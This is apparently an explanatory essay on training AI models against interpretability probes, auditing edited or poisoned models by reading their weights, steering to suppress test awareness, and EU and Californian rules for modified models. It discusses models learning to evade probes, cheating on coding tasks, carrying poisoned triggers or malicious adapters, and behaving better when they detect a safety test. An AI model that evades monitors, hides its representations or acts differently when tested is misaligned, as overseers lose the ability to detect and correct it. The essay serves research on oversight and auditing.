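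Goodfire's long-term plan also differs from penalising bad thoughts, because developers would split each training update into labelled components and choose which to apply. A reply to *Goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that this helps only if developers can correctly interpret all the components, since otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. In SAEs, an obvious place for this is the reconstruction error, which no feature label describes. A filter that inspects only labelled features would let through anything the model learned there. Nobody has measured how much a model would learn that way.

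### What the frozen copy shows

Goodfire's first answer is to read rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, as it did in its work on hallucination. Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 candidate corrections, once with activations from the frozen original and once with those from the trained model. The two sets of chosen corrections succeeded about equally often.

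This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' prediction. If a probe had stopped working on the trained model, it should have chosen corrections that Gemini graded lower. However, the comparison used a single training run, and Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels. In Goodfire's summary, Prasad and colleagues call the result "only a first data point".

The probes that monitor answers for false claims, by contrast, never contributed to the reward. On the trained model, they caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. They would therefore wrongly flag about 10 true claims for every 100 false claims in the answers. These probes had scored 0.94 on validation data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the two results measure different things, and in the later test the software also had to find the claims itself. We therefore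 can't tell from these results how much training harmed the probes, if at all.

Hallucination may also be an easy case. Training usually finds the easiest way to increase reward, so the DeepMind employee argues that an intervention only has to be harder to evade than the wanted behaviour is to learn. Prasad and colleagues think this was true of their corrections, but accept that more training could change it. An honest solution to a hard programming problem is harder to learn than a cautious correction, and in Wong and colleagues' experiments on such problems, most models trained against a general probe ended up cheating. A convincing test of the frozen copy would need a task where honest behaviour is hard to learn.

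The DeepMind employee worries more about regularly retraining the probe than about keeping it fixed. A model that evades a fixed probe may still represent the concept in a way that a new probe could find after training. If the developer keeps fitting new probes and training the model against them, the model comes under pressure to become unreadable to any kind of probe. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a model had once shifted its representation in a way a new probe could follow, it would probably do the same next time.

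Even a small risk adds up, though. If each retraining has a 2% chance of pushing the concept out of a probe's reach, the chance that it remains readable after 50 rounds is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The 2% figure is invented, but Fel and colleagues found a similar effect. After repeated deletions, linear probes could no longer detect a feature that the network was still using.

### Separate tools for training and testing

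In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath also proposes using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. A training tool has to be fast because it runs constantly, whereas a developer can use slower, more thorough tools for a single inspection before release. McGrath suggests SAEs, transcoders and parameter components for training. He would reserve for testing AI agents that investigate a model at length, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

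The value of a second tool depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a model could misbehave in 100 ways, and training removes the 80 that the training tool detects. A testing tool that also detects 80% of misbehaviour will find about 16 of the remaining 20 if what it misses is unrelated to what the first tool misses. If both tools miss the same 20, the model will pass the test with all of them intact.

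McGrath concedes in a footnote that the most successful tools so far all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the tools can be. A model might learn to compute in ways that these tools can't easily recover, so he is more hopeful about activation oracles and other tools that can describe a wider range of computations. But more flexible tools can also describe things that aren't there, as happened when researchers asked Claude to interpret small image classifiers.

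### An experiment that could decide

In the discussion of Goodfire's funding, McGrath wrote that he would endorse these techniques for a risky use such as a frontier training run only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". This surprised one critic, who had expected Goodfire to sell the techniques to frontier companies almost immediately. The critic now favoured research on the size of the effect. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how training changes detection, which researchers can measure.

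The DeepMind employee lists several open questions: whether training against a probe also defeats activation oracles, whether researchers can fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and how much harder evasion is when no gradient passes through the probe. A single experiment could address all three. One team would give a model a known tendency to cheat, then train some copies on behaviour alone, some with a frozen probe and some with a probe that is retrained every few steps. Another team, without knowing which copy was which, would use tools that played no part in the training to look for cheating. A record of each copy's actions would show which answers were dishonest.

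The experiment has to report how much misbehaviour remains and how serious it is, as well as how much the testing tools catch. Suppose ordinary training leaves 100 cheats in every 1,000 answers and the tools catch 80 of them, while training with a probe leaves 10 and the tools catch 2. The critics would be right that detection had fallen, from 80% to 20%, but the number of undetected cheats would also have fallen, from 20 to 8. The developer might still prefer the second model, unless the 8 were much worse than the 20. The experiment also has to run for far longer than 360 training steps, because both sides expect any evasion to become more likely with more training.

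Without such results, people disagree about who has to prove what. A commenter on the DeepMind employee's essay fears that companies will use any technique that helps until somebody proves that it teaches models to hide things, and thinks companies should have to show that it doesn't. The employee replies that other researchers could easily run the test, but that besides concealment they would have to show that the training had failed at its job or had broken a tool people really need. The employee doesn't yet trust any lie detector for models and considers it unsettled whether interpretability is useful for testing at all.

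Who does the research also matters. The critic whom McGrath had surprised said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements, some of them secret, not to criticise the company, and that it was not the best group to study the risks of its own method. McGrath answered that the company no longer includes such agreements in its default paperwork.

### Finding an edit from outside

Anyone who has both the original and the edited weights can find an edit by subtracting one set from the other, as Syed did with Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Even a change to a single weight shows up. It is harder to work out what the changes do, or to detect an edit when the developer has not released the original weights.

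Comparing weights cannot detect steering, because steering leaves the stored weights unchanged. An auditor who receives an exact copy of a hosted model's weights could therefore test a different system from the one customers use. To rule this out, the auditor also has to inspect the software that runs the model.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much a language model, Astra, could learn about another model by reading only its weights. They trained small language models with 190 million weights each, some of them on poisoned text that taught them to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain keyword. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and didn't let it run any code.

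| Which of the two is poisoned or malicious? | Astra | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter or harmless one | 23 of 32 | 1% |

The last column is calculated as if every case were independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first two rows come from repeated readings of the same models, and the adapter tests reuse only four adapters. Two of these made a model lie or run a scam, and the other two made it talk as if to a child, or sound depressed and reluctant to help.

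Astra never found the keyword or described the malicious behaviour. It recognised the model poisoned during training because that model's embeddings for some very rare tokens had changed from their starting values, while the clean model's had not. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary. An attacker might therefore remove this clue by keeping rare tokens out of the gibberish. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained it to stop writing early.

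The difference between the first two rows makes sense. The model poisoned throughout training was trained separately from the clean one, so the two differed in many ways, while the model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with small changes spread across its weights. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Astra, also did well on the easy case, answering correctly in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. On the harder case, it answered correctly in 8 of the 21 runs it finished and ran out of turns in another 11.

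A real auditor also doesn't know that exactly one of two models is bad. Suppose 10 models in every 1,000 are malicious and an auditor judges each model correctly 72% of the time, Astra's success rate on the adapters. The auditor would flag about 7 malicious models and 277 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 40 would be correct. The auditor could still use the flags to choose which models to test further, but a flag alone would not justify rejecting a model.

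Kundu had more success with Claude Opus 5.5 on a different problem. For each of three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, Opus had to identify which one had been fine-tuned to flatter users. It had only the weights and the model's vocabulary, which it could analyse with code, and it was right in all six attempts. In the MIT group's version of the test, Astra failed all four attempts from weights alone, but got all three pairs right when it could also see the models' attention patterns on prompts it had written. The two studies used different fine-tuned models, so they don't show that Opus is better at reading weights. Astra's improvement suggests that auditors should be allowed to run a model and inspect its activations.

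### Familiar answers to unfamiliar networks

Part of what looks like reading weights is guessing from experience. Kundu asked Opus which language each of three small text models had learned. The right answers were English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters, but Opus answered English in all 15 runs. Although it was poor at identifying the training data, it was good at finding structure in the weights. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, and in every run its list of the attention heads that copy earlier text included the right one.

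*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, from November 2026, studies this problem in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus saw the weights as text, without tools or the names of the classes. Some of its calculations were impressive. For example, it worked out that one group of networks had stopped after about three training updates. These networks keep a running average that starts at 1 and retains nine tenths of its old value at each update. After three updates, the part left from the start is:

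0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Opus found values close to this in the weights and drew the right conclusion.

Opus did much worse at identifying what the networks were for. On classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs, it named the dataset and noticed that the outputs fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. The study then renumbered the outputs of one classifier without changing what it could do. Opus found the two groups in their new positions but named them in the usual order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. When Opus read a satellite photograph classifier that was 99.57% accurate, it said with 70% confidence that the classifier recognised photos of animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

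Most of these results come from single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. The mistakes still matter for audits, because dangerous behaviour is likely to be the unfamiliar part of a model that otherwise looks familiar. Goworek and colleagues saw the same weakness when Astra read the weights of a network for a game of Whac-A-Mole. Astra located all nine holes and named the game, but described the player as hitting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually had to stand on the hole and do nothing.

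### Steering a model that suspects a test

An auditor who can change a model's activations can also use edits as tests. A model that detects a safety test may behave better than in ordinary use. Telling it that the situation is real may not help, because it could treat the message as part of the test. With steering, the auditor can instead weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this use of steering as "just really useful".

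Anthropic reported such a test in the system card, a document on safety and capabilities, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When its researchers suppressed representations associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The results without suppression had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

The result needs the usual comparison with random directions of the same size, because a strong edit can cause bad behaviour just by disturbing the model. It also helps to check that the model has stopped treating the situation as a test, not just stopped mentioning it. The DeepMind employee, writing in early 2026, considered the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental and thought Anthropic's safety conclusions did not yet depend on them.

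The dispute over training also affects the use of steering in tests. If a developer trains a model against a probe for test awareness, the model may learn to represent tests in a way the probe doesn't detect. Suppressing the direction the probe detects would then change little, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model's good behaviour didn't depend on recognising the test.

### Modified models in European and Californian law

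An audit may find that an edit has made a model dangerous, but the law still has to determine who is responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting how it works and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The change has to alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, and the suggested measure is computing power:

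computing power for the modification > ⅓ × computing power for the original training

If the modifier doesn't know the second figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes 10²³ operations, or 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk. A modifier who crosses the threshold takes on the provider's duties only for the modification. The original provider's own later changes, however small, count as part of the same model's life, so the provider's existing duties continue.

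California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version. The law sets no amount of computing power for a substantial modification, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

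| Who makes the change | European guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A covered developer, to its own model | Existing duties continue | New report if the model is substantially modified |
| An outsider, with a small edit | Not a provider | Not a covered developer |
| An outsider, using over a third of the original computing power | Provider, for the modification | Covered only if the outsider's own training is large enough |

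### Fifty batches and the one-third rule

Feature edits need so little computing power that they should fall far below the European threshold. Kundu's largest edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B allowed Opus 50 batches of 64 practice problems. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, the total would have been about:

50 × 64 × 32,768 × 2 × 800 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations

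A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 200,000 times more. It's unclear whether the computing power Opus used to design the edit would also count, but including it would hardly change the answer. Kundu paid $83.38 for all ten experiments in the study. At $4 per million input tokens, the lowest price for new text, that buys at most 21 million tokens. If Opus used a trillion weights for each token, which is only a guess, those tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/800 of the threshold.

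The edit therefore does not seem to make its author a provider under the one-third measure, although it raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%. This is an inference from the guidelines, not an official ruling. A regulator that looked only at computing power would miss the change, but the Commission calls the measure indicative, so it could still decide that a small edit had changed a model's capabilities significantly.

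The threshold is easy to apply, though, and it spares the many people who adapt small open models from paperwork meant for large companies. Finishing more mathematics problems also doesn't make Qwen3.5-0.8B dangerous. The gap would matter more if someone used an equally small edit to unlock a harmful ability in a much larger open model. The person who made the edit might not count as a provider, and the original provider might not know about it. Other laws could still apply, including the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, under which a substantial change can make someone responsible regardless of how much computing it used.

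SB 53 is better suited to edits that a large developer makes to its own model, because the developer can define a substantial modification by changes in behaviour, though it could also define the term narrowly. Judging by the law's definitions, an outsider who edits a downloaded model is probably not covered, even if the model is very large, because the outsider didn't use the computing power that trained it.

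### Access, records and re-testing

Rules about edits are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can inspect the model. To evaluate a general-purpose model, the Commission can request access to it under the AI Act through an API or other technical means, including source code. SB 53 gives the state no comparable general right of inspection, but it requires large developers to report how far they involved outside evaluators. For edited models, useful access would include the weights before and after the edit, activations during tests, and the software that serves the model to customers.

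Keeping exact records of small edits takes little effort. Syed's smallest successful repair fits in about 800 bytes, so a developer could store every change along with its purpose and test results. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from all the weights, would let an auditor confirm that the model under test matches the record. For steering, the record would need to include the direction, its layer and strength, and when the software applies it. A developer that trains on internal signals should also record which probes it used, so that testers can choose different ones.

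The computing power an edit uses and the number of weights it changes are poor guides to how much re-testing it needs. A developer could run a short set of tests after every edit, covering refusals, dangerous abilities and unrelated tasks, and repeat the full safety assessment whenever a result moved by more than a preset limit. Some edits, such as those that change how a model represents honesty or being tested, should lead to a full assessment regardless of the scores, because they could alter the results of the short tests.
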